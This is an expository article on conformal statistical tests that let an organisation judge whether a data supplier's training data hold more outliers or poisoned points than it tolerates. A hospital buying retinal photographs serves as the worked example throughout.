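# Statistical tests for contaminated or poisoned training data from other parties

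## What does it mean to test a supplier's data for contamination?

A contamination test is a statistical procedure for an organisation that trains a model partly on other people's data. The organisation uses a small sample to judge whether those data contain more unsuitable points than it is willing to accept. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, instead use "contamination" to mean that a language model saw a dataset during training.

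Suppose a hospital wants a model to grade diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, from photographs of the back of the eye. It has only 100 graded photographs, which is too few, and ten other hospitals offer to sell it more. Each sends 40 photographs as a first instalment. Some of the 400 look just like the buyer's own, while others were taken with different cameras or graded according to a different practice. The buyer must decide which hospitals to keep buying from. In *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition*, Vejling, Pandey and colleagues (2025) simulated a purchase of this size with two public collections of retinal images. One represented the buyer's kind of photograph, and the other supplied the ones that differed.

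The hospital that buys the data, tests it and trains on it is the *receiver*, and each of the ten sellers is a *supplier*. P0 is the probability distribution that the receiver's own photographs and their grades come from. A graded photograph that comes from P0 is an *inlier*, and one that comes from any other distribution is an *outlier*. An outlier can be a good photograph, such as a sharper image from a newer kind of camera that will never be used on the receiver's patients. An ordinary photograph with a wrong grade can also be an outlier, because the grade is part of the data point.

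Vejling and colleagues describe each supplier by a mixture model, which they take from Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2009), in *Semi-supervised novelty detection*. A data point from supplier k follows the distribution

(1 − π_k) P0 + π_k P_k.

The supplier can be thought of as tossing a biased coin for each photograph, sending an outlier with probability π_k, its *contamination factor*, and an inlier otherwise. The outliers follow a distribution P_k, which is unknown to the receiver and may differ between suppliers. P_k must not contain a share of P0, or the same data would fit many values of π_k. A supplier with π_k = 0.1 sends four outliers among 40 photographs on average, but a given batch may contain one or eight. The receiver cares more about π_k than about the count in the batch, because π_k also applies to photographs it has not bought yet.

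### The null hypothesis and the two errors

The receiver first sets a *tolerated threshold* π_th, the largest contamination factor it will accept. For each supplier k, it then tests the null hypothesis π_k ≤ π_th, where π_k is that supplier's contamination factor. The receiver treats the supplier as acceptable unless there is sufficient evidence that π_k exceeds π_th.

Suppose a specialist could sort the 40 photographs into inliers and outliers without mistakes, and let π_th be 0.1. A supplier exactly at the threshold sends five or more outliers with probability 0.37, seven or more with probability 0.10, and ten or more with probability 0.005. Each of these probabilities is a *p-value*, the chance that a supplier at the edge of the tolerated range would produce a batch at least as bad as the one observed. Five outliers are therefore weak evidence against a supplier, and ten are strong evidence.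 The p-value is not the probability that the supplier is acceptable, which would also depend on how common bad suppliers are. A p-value is valid if, when the null hypothesis is true, it is α or less with probability at most α, whatever α the receiver picks.

Suppose the hospital rejects a supplier whenever the p-value is at most 0.1, which here means seven or more outliers. If it rejects a supplier whose contamination factor is 0.1 or lower, it commits a *type I error* and loses usable photographs. The rule keeps the probability of this error below 10 percent for each such supplier. The *power* of the test is the probability of rejecting a supplier whose factor exceeds the threshold. With perfect sorting, it would be about 98 percent for a supplier at π_k = 0.3 but only 39 percent for one at 0.15. The receiver chooses the type I error rate directly, but power then depends on the sample size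 and how far the supplier's factor is above the threshold.

The hospital has no such specialist, which is why it needs a test. In practice, software scores how unusual each photograph looks, and the hospital converts that score into a conformal p-value by ranking it against the scores of its own held-back photographs. This method mistakes some outliers for inliers, which reduces the test's power.

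A supplier that a hospital's test does not reject may still be unacceptable. In one set of simulations, Vejling and colleagues spread the contamination factors of ten suppliers evenly between 0 and 1, so that on average nine were above a threshold of 0.1. The four versions of their test caught between 76 and 81 percent of the suppliers above that threshold. Roughly one in five unacceptable suppliers therefore stayed on the list, and the hospital could not tell them apart from the acceptable ones.

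Blanchard and colleagues proved that, without assumptions about the distributions, a receiver can compute a useful lower bound on the contamination factor but no useful upper bound, however much data it has. Outliers can resemble inliers arbitrarily closely, so a sample that looks clean may still contain a large share of them. The proof excludes data that can take only finitely many values, for which they expect that an upper bound exists. A hospital can therefore establish that a supplier's factor exceeds 0.1 but not, without such assumptions, that it is below 0.1, so passing the test does not certify that the supplier's data are clean.

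### Three questions about the same batch

"Checking data for outliers" can refer to any of three questions, and a method suited to one can give misleading results for the others.

One question is whether a single photograph comes from P0. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, treat this as a separate null hypothesis for each point. Testing each image helps the receiver weed out bad ones, but the number flagged is a poor guide to the supplier's data as a whole, because testing 40 clean photographs at the 5 percent level will flag two on average.

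Another question is whether the batch as a whole contains any outliers. The null hypothesis is that all 40 photographs come from P0. Evidence can add up across a batch even when no single image stands out. If a supplier's camera runs slightly dark, each photograph may fall within the receiver's normal range, but 40 slightly dark photographs in a row would be unlikely by chance. Magnani, Sesia and Solari (2023), in *Collective Outlier Detection and Enumeration with Conformalized Closed Testing*, built a method for such cases and tried it on batches of 10,000 simulated particle collisions, where the unusual collisions are rare and differ only slightly from the rest. It gave much more informative results than a search for individual outliers. The method also gives a lower bound on the number of outliers in the batch, without necessarily identifying them.

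The hospital wants to know whether the fraction of outliers in a supplier's data exceeds a tolerated level, π_th. This differs from asking whether a batch contains any outliers. A supplier with a contamination factor of 0.05 has an 87 percent chance of sending at least one outlier among 40 photographs, but a hospital with a threshold of 0.1 should still buy from it. The two questions are the same only when π_th = 0, and the problem is then the classical one of deciding whether two samples share a distribution.

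There are two reasons not to set the threshold at zero. First, a zero-tolerance test becomes stricter as the sample grows. A supplier with one outlier in a hundred will probably send none among 40 photographs but will almost certainly send some among 1,000, and a sensitive enough test will then reject the supplier for a flaw that may not matter. Second, outliers can be useful. Vejling and colleagues ran a companion experiment on optical coherence tomography scans, which are cross-sectional images of the retina. A model trained on the receiver's own scans alone was right 59.5 percent of the time. Adding scans from suppliers picked at random raised this to 69.4 percent, and choosing suppliers with full knowledge of their true contamination factors raised it only to 69.5 percent, so the contaminated scans were nearly as useful as the clean ones. The same held for three other image collections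 out of the eight they examined in this way.

The threshold is thus a practical choice about the model that can't be made by statistics alone. Vejling and colleagues suggest training a model with each value on a grid and keeping the value that gives the best accuracy on the receiver's held-back data. This is sensible for differences between cameras, but less so for deliberate sabotage, which may not reduce accuracy on ordinary images.

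### Who supplies the data, and in what form

Vejling and colleagues separate three kinds of supplier. An honest supplier's data may differ unintentionally, as when a hospital uses another make of X-ray machine. A dishonest supplier sells artificial data as real, such as invented social media accounts offered on a marketplace as genuine users. A malicious supplier makes or alters data to damage the model, as with fake reviews planted in a recommendation system. Data from all three can be *contaminated*, meaning they contain outliers for whatever reason. Data are *poisoned* only if someone altered or chose them to do harm. NIST, the US standards institute, lists poisoning among the main attacks on both predictive and generative AI systems.

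They state that their test is meant to protect honest suppliers. It guarantees acceptable suppliers protection from wrongful exclusion, but it doesn't guarantee that the receiver will catch an unacceptable one. They measured the test's power on outliers that nobody had designed to escape detection.

What the receiver can test also depends on what reaches it, and three settings matter here.

In the *raw-data* setting, the supplier hands over the data points themselves, so the receiver can open and score every photograph and discard any if necessary. The hospital in the example works this way, and Vejling and colleagues name the lack of privacy protection as a limitation of their procedure.

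In *federated learning*, the photographs stay with the suppliers. Each supplier trains a local model on its own data and passes on only the resulting updates, often gradients (lists of numbers used to adjust the model's parameters). These updates then go into a shared global model. UKAuthority's *ICO provides considerations for use of federated learning* gives a plain account of the process. *Federated learning*, guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, distinguishes a centralised form, in which a server co-ordinates the suppliers, from a decentralised one, in which they communicate directly.

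*Secure multi-party computation* is a family of cryptographic protocols that let several parties process their data jointly without disclosing it to one another, according to the UK government's *Cost-benefit awareness tool*. The parties see only the result they agreed to compute. The *Reference table* from the ICO, the UK data protection regulator, lists joint analysis and neural network training among its uses, and heavy computation and communication among its drawbacks.

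A hospital that receives only gradients has no photographs to compare with its own. It would need to know roughly what a normal gradient looks like, and a batch of unusual patients can produce an abnormal gradient without any contamination. Under multi-party computation, the hospital does not see individual gradients either, so it cannot test them unless the parties build the test into the computation.

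### How the outliers got into the batch

The mixture model makes the mild assumption that outliers arise as if by coin toss. Robust statistics, the study of methods that withstand partly corrupted data, also considers harsher assumptions. In *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing*, Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) describe three models that are easy to apply to the hospital example.

*Huber contamination*, named after the statistician Peter Huber, is the mixture model again, in which every photograph independently has the same chance of being an outlier and all outliers come from one distribution. Under *oblivious corruption*, an adversary prepares, say, four photographs and chooses their places in the file of 40 before the clean photographs exist. The adversary can design the four to work together but cannot tailor them to the other 36. Under *adaptive corruption*, the adversary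 sees all 40 clean photographs first, then removes the four whose removal helps it most and replaces them with whatever works best alongside the rest.

How much an adaptive adversary gains from seeing the file depends on the task. Canonne and colleagues studied the basic task of deciding whether a cloud of points in many dimensions centres on the origin or some distance away from it. When the number of dimensions is very large, the number of points a tester needs grows with the cube of the corrupted share ε against an oblivious adversary and with its square against an adaptive one. At ε = 0.01, the tester needs about a hundred times as many points against the adaptive adversary, ignoring logarithmic factors. They infer that keeping training data secret could be a partial defence against poisoning.

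Blanc and Valiant (2024) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*. They proved that any method that withstands oblivious corruption also withstands adaptive corruption if the user collects a larger sample and runs the method on a random part of it. The two results are compatible because the sample must be larger by a polynomial factor. In the general theorem, the required sample size grows with the fourth power of the original size, and for 40 photographs that power alone is 2.56 million. The equivalence matters for theory, but it gives no practical protection to a hospital with ten small batches.

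Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, studied the simpler task of telling two fully known distributions apart. They found that adaptive corruption is hardly worse than oblivious corruption at a slightly higher rate. Misjudging the corruption rate can do far more harm. For some pairs of distributions they constructed, if the standard robust test is set for a rate just below the true one, its two error probabilities add up to nearly 1 as the sample grows, which is no better than deciding without looking at the data.

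All three studies treat corruption as an obstacle to answering some other question, whereas the receiver wants to know the corrupted share itself. Their sample sizes therefore do not carry over, but the warning about assumptions still applies. Vejling and colleagues derive their error guarantee from random mixing, under which the inliers in a batch look like a random draw from P0. Even an honest hospital can depart from this assumption if it sends its photographs in long runs from one camera. A malicious hospital can violate it deliberately, because it owns the clean photographs and can always look at them before deciding what to change. The receiver cannot prevent this through secrecy, because it can hide only its own reference photographs.

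## How are outlier scores turned into a test of the contaminated fraction?

The conformal data contamination test of Vejling and colleagues starts from the receiver's own data, the *reference sample*, which in the hospital example is 100 graded photographs. The hospital uses 60 of them to fit an *outlier score*, a number that is low when a photograph fits the reference sample poorly, and sets the other 40 aside as a *calibration sample*. It then scores each photograph from a supplier, ranks that score among the 40 calibration scores, and combines the ranks into one p-value for the hypothesis that the supplier's contamination factor is at most π_th. The ranking step comes from conformal inference, a family of methods that attach error guarantees to the output of almost any prediction algorithm. Vejling and colleagues added the combining step, since earlier methods of this kind tested only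 whether a batch contained any outliers.

### Ranking one photograph

The hospital cannot tell whether a photograph's outlier score of −3.2 is unusual until it knows how ordinary photographs score. It learns this from the 40 calibration photographs, which, like the supplier's, are scored by the model but not used to fit it. The 60 fitting photographs would be a poor comparison, because a model tends to give better scores to the data it was fitted to than to new data of the same kind, so an ordinary new photograph would look unusual beside them.

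With N calibration photographs, the *conformal p-value* of photograph i is

p_i = (1 + number of calibration photographs that score no higher than photograph i) / (N + 1).

With N = 40, a photograph that scores below the whole calibration sample has a p-value of 1/41, or about 0.024. One that scores above exactly three calibration photographs has a p-value of 4/41, or about 0.098, and one that scores above them all has a p-value of 1. The extra 1 in the numerator counts the photograph itself, so the p-value is its rank among the 41 scores divided by 41.

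Biscio, Mazoyer and Vejling (2025), in *Conformal novelty detection for replicate point patterns with FDR or FWER control*, connect this idea to a Monte Carlo test that Barnard described in 1963, which ranks an observed statistic among simulated ones. Here, real photographs replace the simulations, so the user doesn't need a formula for P0.

The guarantee depends on *exchangeability*. Random variables are exchangeable if shuffling their order leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck are also exchangeable, but they are not independent, because an ace on the first card makes an ace on the second less likely.

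Suppose that photograph i is an inlier, that its score is exchangeable with the 40 calibration scores, and that there are no ties. Its score is then equally likely to have any of the 41 ranks, so its p-value is uniform on the values 1/41, 2/41, …, 1. The probability of a p-value of 0.1 or less is 4/41, just under 0.1. In general, for any level α, the probability of a p-value of α or less is at most α. Bates and colleagues note that ties can only make the p-values of inliers more conservative.

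This argument does not depend on P0 or on the quality of the score. A score that assigned random numbers to photographs would still give inliers uniform p-values, but it would give outliers uniform p-values too, making the two indistinguishable. A bad score therefore reduces the test's power but does not cause the receiver to reject acceptable suppliers too often.

For a batch that mixes inliers and outliers, Vejling and colleagues need a slightly stronger assumption, that the inliers are exchangeable with the calibration photographs given the outliers. Knowing which outliers are in the batch then doesn't help predict how its inliers rank. The paper names time series as a setting where exchangeability fails.

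### Counting the photographs that look normal

If all 40 photographs were inliers, their p-values would be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Outliers tend to have p-values near 0 if the score distinguishes them well from inliers. A contaminated batch therefore has fewer high p-values than expected, and the *Storey-type test* measures that shortage.

The receiver picks a *cut-off* λ in advance and counts the photographs with p-values above it. Call this count T, and call those photographs normal-looking. About a share 1 − λ of the inliers should be among them. If no outlier is, T will be close to m(1 − π)(1 − λ), where m is the size of the batch and π the supplier's contamination factor. Solving for π gives the *Storey estimator*, named after the statistician John Storey:

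estimate of π = 1 − T / (m(1 − λ)).

If 27 of 40 photographs look normal at λ = 0.1, the estimated contaminated fraction is 1 − 27/(0.9 × 40) = 0.25. With a higher cut-off λ, fewer outliers pass as normal, so the estimate is less biased, but it is also noisier because fewer photographs are counted.

An estimate of 0.25 is well above a threshold of 0.1, but with 40 photographs the difference could be due to chance. The receiver needs the probability that an acceptable supplier would produce a count as low as the observed count, t.

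Start with a supplier exactly at the threshold. The receiver does not know how many of its m photographs are inliers, but under the mixture model that number follows a binomial distribution. The probability of k inliers is

B(k) = C(m, k) (1 − π_th)^k π_th^(m − k),

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k photographs out of m.

Given k inliers, T is the number of inliers above the cut-off plus the number of outliers above it. The receiver knows nothing about the outliers, so it has no way to calculate their part. Vejling and colleagues replace that part by zero, the smallest value it could have. The total can be t or less only if the inliers' part is t or less, so

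P(T ≤ t) ≤ Σ B(k) × P(at most t of the k inliers lie above λ),

where the sum runs over k from 0 to m.

The probability on the right involves only inliers and calibration photographs. If k is t or less, this probability is 1. Otherwise, at most t inliers lie above the cut-off exactly when the inlier ranked r = k − t from the bottom lies at or below it. Because the scores are exchangeable, their order is like that of a shuffled deck with a black card for each of the N calibration scores and a red card for each of the k inliers. The number of black cards before red card number r follows the *negative hypergeometric distribution*. Adding 1 to this number and dividing by N + 1 gives the p-value of the inlier ranked r.

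Biscio and colleagues give the formula, which they derived for data such as the positions of sweat glands in skin samples. The r-th lowest of k inlier p-values equals j/(N + 1) with probability

C(j + r − 2, r − 1) × C(N + k − j − r + 1, k − r) / C(N + k, k).

The denominator counts the possible orders of the black and red cards. The first factor counts the orders of the j − 1 black and r − 1 red cards before the r-th red one, and the second counts the orders of the cards after it. Adding these probabilities for every j with j/(N + 1) ≤ λ gives the chance that the inlier lies at or below the cut-off.

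The *contamination p-value* of a supplier is the whole sum, with the observed count in place of t:

u = Σ B(k) × P(at most T of the k inliers lie above λ).

The p-value was calculated at π_th, but it is valid for every contamination factor up to π_th, which is the full range the null hypothesis covers. A supplier with less contamination sends more inliers on average, so a low inlier count is even less likely than it is at π_th.

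This derivation requires no assumption about what the outliers look like, so they could come from a broken camera, a different grading practice or several sources at once. The calculation places every outlier at or below the cut-off. Any outlier above it adds to T, which makes rejection less likely. The probability of wrongly rejecting an acceptable supplier therefore stays at or below the level the receiver chose.

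The p-value is exact, meaning it equals the true probability of a count that low, if the supplier is exactly at the threshold and every outlier falls at or below the cut-off. If some outliers fall above the cut-off and are counted as normal, the receiver rejects borderline suppliers less often than its chosen significance level allows.

### A batch of 40 photographs

This example uses m = 40, π_th = 0.1 and λ = 0.1, and assumes at first that the hospital has many thousands of calibration photographs. A p-value above 0.1 means that a photograph scores above the lowest tenth of P0. Each inlier does so with probability 0.9, independently of the others. A photograph from a supplier at the threshold is an inlier with probability 0.9, so if no outlier passes as normal, each photograph looks normal with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The count T follows a binomial distribution with 40 trials and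 success probability 0.81, which has a mean of 32.4.

| Normal-looking photographs out of 40 | Storey estimate of π | p-value, very large calibration sample | p-value, 40 calibration photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 0.28 | 0.013 | 0.032 |
| 27 | 0.25 | 0.030 | 0.057 |
| 28 | 0.22 | 0.064 | 0.096 |

With the very large calibration sample, a hospital that tests at the 5 percent level rejects a supplier if 27 or fewer of its 40 photographs look normal, which means at least 13 look odd. A specialist who could sort the photographs without mistakes would need only eight outliers to reject at the same level. The hospital needs more because some inliers also fall below the cut-off. On average, a supplier at the threshold sends 36 inliers, of which 3.6 look odd by chance.

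The calculation assumed that the score catches every outlier. The *hit rate*, d, is the share of outliers that score at or below the cut-off. If d were 0.6, four outliers in ten would look normal, and the chance that a photograph from the borderline supplier looks normal would rise from 0.81 to 0.85. The probability of 27 or fewer normal-looking photographs would then be about 0.004, while the reported p-value would still be 0.030, so the supplier would get far more protection than the hospital promised.

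With only 40 calibration photographs, the possible p-values are multiples of 1/41, and the largest one below 0.1 is λ = 4/41. A photograph now looks normal if it scores above the fourth-lowest calibration photograph. Where that fourth-lowest score falls within P0 depends on chance. Bates and colleagues use a known result that the share of inliers below it follows a Beta distribution, here with parameters 4 and 37. The share averages 9.8 percent, but in nine purchases out of ten it would fall anywhere between about 3.5 and 18 percent.

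Gazin, Blanchard and Roquain (2023), in *Transductive conformal inference with adaptive scores*, proved that the p-values of inliers behave like draws from a *Pólya urn*, in which each ball drawn is returned with another of the same kind. For the hospital, the urn starts with 37 balls marked "normal" and four marked "odd". The first inlier looks normal with probability 37/41, or 0.902. If it does, the probability for the next one rises to 38/42, or 0.905; if it does not, the probability falls to 37/42, or 0.881. The probability changes because each inlier gives some evidence of where the line lies, and the same line applies to all the others.

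These small shifts add up over a batch. The standard deviation of T rises from about 2.5 to about 3.0, so low counts become more common even among acceptable suppliers. A count of 27 now gives a p-value of 0.057, so the hospital can reject at the 5 percent level only if it sees 26 or fewer normal-looking photographs. The negative hypergeometric formula fully accounts for this extra spread, so the test is valid for a calibration sample of any size.

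Ordering more photographs from the supplier does not remove the uncertainty about the line. Gazin and colleagues give the extreme case of a single calibration point. However large the batch of inliers, the count scoring below that point is equally likely to be any number from zero to the size of the batch.

The guarantee also holds only on average over the calibration samples the hospital might have drawn. Suppose the fourth-lowest calibration score happens to lie above 17.5 percent of P0. A supplier at the threshold whose outliers all look odd then has a 12.5 percent chance of producing 26 or fewer normal-looking photographs, instead of the nominal 3.2 percent. The hospital cannot tell that this has happened, and it uses the same line for all ten suppliers.

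Bates and colleagues offer a stricter alternative for receivers who need more than a guarantee that holds on average across calibration samples. They enlarge each conformal p-value so that, for at least a chosen share of receivers, the p-values are valid for the receiver's own calibration sample. With 1,000 calibration points and a share of 90 percent, one version of their adjustment raises a p-value of 0.025 to 0.038. The larger p-values reduce the test's power to detect outliers.

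### Fixing the count instead of the cut-off

The *Quantile* version of the test turns the Storey-type test round. The receiver fixes a number i₀ in advance and looks at the (i₀ + 1)-th largest p-value in the batch, which I₀ = 27 would make the 28th largest. A low value is evidence of contamination, because it means that too few photographs have high p-values. The matching *Quantile estimator* is

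estimate of π = 1 − (i₀ + 1) / (m(1 − q)),

where q is that p-value. The reasoning is the same as for the Storey estimator: i₀ + 1 photographs have p-values of q or more, and among inliers the share above q should be about 1 − q.

The same proof also works for the Quantile test. The (i₀ + 1)-th largest p-value is at most x exactly when no more than i₀ of the p-values exceed x, so the receiver can use the earlier bound with i₀ as the count and q as the cut-off. With i₀ = 27, a very large calibration sample and q = 0.1, the contamination p-value is again 0.030. Like the Storey-type test, the Quantile test is valid for a calibration sample of any size. It is exact for a supplier at the threshold if no outlier has a p-value above q.

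### Why the ordinary Fisher test fails

Both of these tests ignore how far a p-value lies from the cut-off. A photograph at 0.09 counts the same as one at 0.001. *Fisher's combination test*, which dates from 1925, uses the actual values through the statistic

F = −2 Σ log p_i.

A p-value of 0.5 adds 1.4 to this sum and a p-value of 1/41 adds 7.4, so a few very odd photographs can make F large. If the m p-values are independent and uniform, F follows a chi-square distribution with 2m degrees of freedom. For 40 photographs, F then has a mean of 80 and exceeds 101.9 with probability 0.05.

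Conformal p-values are not independent, because the receiver ranks every photograph against the same calibration sample. If that sample contains unusually high scores, all the supplier's inliers get low p-values. With two calibration photographs and two inliers, for example, there are six equally likely orders of calibration and inlier scores. In three of them, no calibration score falls between the two inliers, so they have the same p-value. The p-values therefore match half the time, whereas two independent p-values with three possible values would match only a third of the time.

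Bates and colleagues proved that the correlation between the p-values of any two inliers is 1/(N + 2), and that it stays the same after any finite transformation of the p-values, including the logarithm. With 40 calibration photographs the correlation is only 1/42, but a batch of 40 has 780 pairs, and together they raise the variance of F by a factor of 1.93. The ordinary Fisher test does not correct for this extra variance, so it can indicate outliers when there are none.

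How far the true error rate exceeds the nominal level depends on γ, the ratio of the batch size to the calibration sample size. Bates and colleagues derived the true rate for large samples when the batch contains no outliers. A test at the nominal 5 percent level has an actual error rate of about 12 percent at γ = 1, the hospital's ratio. The rate is 20.5 percent at γ = 3 and approaches 50 percent as γ grows. These rates are again averages over calibration samples. At γ = 3, one receiver in ten has a calibration sample that gives an error rate of 71.7 percent or more.

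Since the variance is too large by a factor of 1 + γ, it is tempting to divide F by √(1 + γ). That makes the test too cautious, because it also shrinks the mean, which was correct to begin with. The correction that Bates and colleagues proved valid for large samples shrinks only the deviation from the mean. The receiver compares

2m + (F − 2m) / √(1 + γ)

with the usual chi-square limit. For 40 photographs and 40 calibration photographs, this is the same as raising the limit for F from 101.9 to 110.9.

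### Fisher and Sum tests with a tolerated fraction

The corrected test still tests only the null hypothesis of no outliers (π_th = 0). Vejling and colleagues extend it to other thresholds with the same argument as before. They drop the outliers' contribution and average over the number of inliers k, which follows a binomial distribution, applying the correction for each k with k/N in place of γ.

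Fisher's statistic needs rearranging first, because dropping the outliers' contribution gives a valid bound only if every term is zero or more and a low total counts as evidence against the supplier. In Fisher's sum, a high total is the evidence, and the outliers provide much of it. Vejling and colleagues therefore use 2 log((N + 1) p_i) for each photograph. This term is zero for a photograph that scores below the entire calibration sample, and it rises with the p-value. Apart from a constant, it is Fisher's term with the sign reversed, so the two tests are identical when π_th = 0.

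The *Sum* version adds the p-values. A low total is again evidence of contamination, and the test gives no special weight to very small p-values. The sum of k independent uniform numbers follows the *Irwin–Hall distribution*, and the receiver corrects for dependence in the same way, with the factor √(1 + k/N). Vejling and colleagues prove a general theorem that covers both versions and, in principle, any other built from an increasing function of the p-values that meets some technical conditions.

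Unlike the Storey and Quantile tests, the Fisher and Sum tests have only an asymptotic guarantee. Their p-values are valid as the calibration sample grows toward infinity, and for 40 photographs they are approximations. Vejling and colleagues relied on an asymptotic guarantee because they had no explicit finite-sample distribution for the sums these tests use.

Simulation could replace the large-sample formula. Gazin and colleagues proved that the joint distribution of the inliers' p-values depends only on N and the number of inliers, whatever the data and the score. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) points out that anyone can therefore sample from it by ranking random numbers. A hospital could draw 40 random numbers to stand for the calibration scores and k more for the inliers, calculate the Fisher or Sum statistic, and repeat this many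 thousands of times for each k. More repetitions would make the simulated distribution more accurate.

### Choosing among the four

For calibration samples of fewer than about 100 points, Vejling and colleagues generally prefer the Storey and Quantile versions because of their finite-sample guarantee. Of these two, the statistic with more possible values can grade the evidence more finely. The Storey statistic is a count of supplier photographs and has about m possible values, while the Quantile statistic is a rank among calibration photographs and has about N. They therefore recommend Storey when the batch is larger than the calibration sample and Quantile when it is smaller. The hospital has 40 of each, so it can use either.

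When calibration data are plentiful, they recommend Fisher or Sum, which have no λ or i₀ to set. Fisher suits low thresholds, where a few very odd photographs are informative, and Sum suits higher ones. This is a rule of thumb based partly on their simulations. A receiver should still choose the version and its setting before seeing the p-values, because the proofs treat λ and i₀ as fixed. A hospital that tried several cut-offs and reported the lowest p-value would lose the guarantee.

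### What can serve as an outlier score

The receiver can use almost any outlier score, and Vejling and colleagues tried 14. The choice mainly affects the distribution of the outliers' p-values, and therefore how often the receiver detects a contaminated supplier.

*One-class* scores use only the 60 fitting photographs. A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around most of them and scores a new photograph by which side of the boundary it is on and how far away it is. An isolation forest repeatedly splits the data at random values and scores a photograph by how many splits it takes to separate it from the rest. Unusual photographs usually take fewer splits.

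An *autoencoder* is a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. In the retinal simulation, the network that Vejling and colleagues used compresses each image from 2,352 numbers to 64 before reconstructing it. The receiver trains the network only on reference photographs, so the network tends to reconstruct unfamiliar kinds of photograph badly. The score is the reconstruction error with its sign reversed, so a poor reconstruction gets a low score.

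None of these scoring methods learns from the suppliers' photographs. If the outliers differ from the reference sample in one feature, such as a faint green tint, nothing in a one-class method's training data would lead it to give that feature more weight than any other. *Adaptive Novelty Detection with False Discovery Rate Guarantee* (Marandon, Lei and colleagues, 2022) uses a *classifier* instead. The hospital would train the classifier to tell the 60 fitting photographs from a second group, made up of the 40 calibration photographs and all 400 from the suppliers. It would then score each photograph by its estimated probability of belonging to the group of 60. Inliers occur in both groups, but outliers occur only in the larger one, so a good classifier gives outliers low scores.

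Marandon and colleagues proved that, for their task of flagging individual outliers, the best possible score ranks points by how much more common they are among outliers than under P0. A perfect classifier of this kind gives the same ranking, even though many points in the larger group are inliers.

Training the classifier on the photographs under test is harmless as long as reshuffling the 440 photographs in the larger group leaves each photograph's score unchanged. The training algorithm may use all 440, but it must not receive any information about which 40 are the hospital's own. Calibration photographs and the suppliers' inliers are then still treated equally. Their scores are no longer independent, because each photograph has influenced the classifier, but they remain exchangeable, which is all the p-values require.

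The hospital could easily break this condition by training the classifier to separate all 100 of its own photographs, including the calibration photographs, from the 400 it received. The classifier would then tend to give the calibration photographs higher scores than the suppliers' inliers. Ordinary photographs from honest suppliers would rank too low, and the hospital would reject too many of them.

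The scores described so far can use the picture alone, in which case they would miss a sharp, ordinary picture of a healthy retina graded "severe". A *class-wise* score treats each grade separately. The hospital fits one score to the reference photographs of each grade and compares a new photograph only with those that share its grade, so the healthy retina stands out among the severe cases. Any of the methods above can take this form, but each fit then has a smaller sample. In the retinal simulation, Vejling and colleagues divided 60 fitting photographs among five grades, an average of 12 for each.

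## How does the contamination factor determine the power of the test?

The power of the test rises as a supplier's contamination factor π moves above the tolerated threshold. How quickly it rises depends on the batch size, the calibration sample size and the share of outliers that the score detects.

### Power with 40 photographs

In the hospital's example, the tolerated threshold and the cut-off are both 0.1. With a very large calibration sample, the hospital rejects a supplier if 27 or fewer of its 40 photographs look normal. Assume for now that every outlier falls at or below the cut-off. The number T of photographs that look normal then follows a binomial distribution with 40 trials and success probability 0.9(1 − π), and the power is the probability that T is 27 or less.

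The table compares this with a specialist who sorts photographs without mistakes and rejects a supplier that sends eight or more outliers. The last column shows the results if the score detects only half of the outliers.

| Contamination factor π | Perfect sorting | Test, all outliers caught | Test, half of outliers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (at the threshold) | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.002 |
| 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
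| 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| 0.30 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| 0.40 | 0.998 | 0.97 | 0.22 |

Even if the score flags every contaminated photograph, a supplier with twice the tolerated contamination goes undetected about two times in three. It sends 28.8 normal-looking photographs on average, compared with 32.4 from a supplier at the threshold. That difference of 3.6 is not much larger than the count's standard deviation of 2.8. At π = 0.3 the difference doubles to 7.2, and the test usually detects the excess contamination.

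The hospital's test has less power than the values in the table, because the hospital has only 40 calibration photographs and must use the stricter limit of 26. Its power, averaged over the calibration samples the hospital might have drawn, is about 0.22 at π = 0.2 and 0.64 at π = 0.3.

### How many photographs the hospital needs

Let s₀ be the expected share of normal-looking photographs from a supplier at the threshold, assuming the score catches all its outliers, and s₁ the expected share from the supplier under test. The usual normal approximation to the binomial gives the batch size needed for 80 percent power at the 5 percent level:

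m ≈ [1.645 √(s₀(1 − s₀)) + 0.842 √(s₁(1 − s₁))]² / (s₀ − s₁)².

If the score catches every outlier, s₀ − s₁ = 0.9(π − 0.1). The numerator stays close to 1 as π changes, so the required batch size m is roughly 1.3/(π − 0.1)². Halving the distance between π and the 0.1 threshold therefore makes the required batch about four times as large.

| Contamination factor π | Perfect sorting | All outliers caught | 80 percent caught | Half caught |
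|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 250 | 500 | 4,300 | never |
| 0.20 | 70 | 130 | 400 | never |
| 0.30 | 20 | 35 | 75 | 1,100 |

The approximation ignores that counts are whole numbers, and correcting for this adds a few photographs to the smallest entries. Perfect sorting roughly halves the number of photographs needed but does not change how that number grows, because a specialist who knows exactly which photographs are outliers still has to decide whether a batch with 15 percent outliers reflects the supplier's habits or chance.

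These figures also assume a very large calibration sample, and a larger batch cannot fully make up for a small calibration sample. With 40 calibration photographs and a score that catches every outlier, the power against a supplier at π = 0.2 levels off at about 0.60 as the batch grows. At π = 0.3 the power still approaches 1, because the contamination is too large for an unlucky calibration sample to explain.

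Magnani and colleagues quantify this loss for the simpler hypothesis that there are no outliers. They study the rank test that is best at detecting slight contamination of a known form. Its efficiency relative to a test designed with all the distributions known equals the share of calibration points in the combined sample. With 40 calibration photographs and 40 from the supplier, that share is one half, so the rank test needs about twice as many supplier photographs as the other test.

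### When the score misses outliers

The "never" entries in the table come from a limit that more data cannot overcome. As before, the hit rate d is the share of outliers that score at or below the cut-off λ. A supplier's photograph looks normal if it is an inlier that scores above the cut-off, with probability (1 − π)(1 − λ), or an outlier that also scores above it, with probability π(1 − d).

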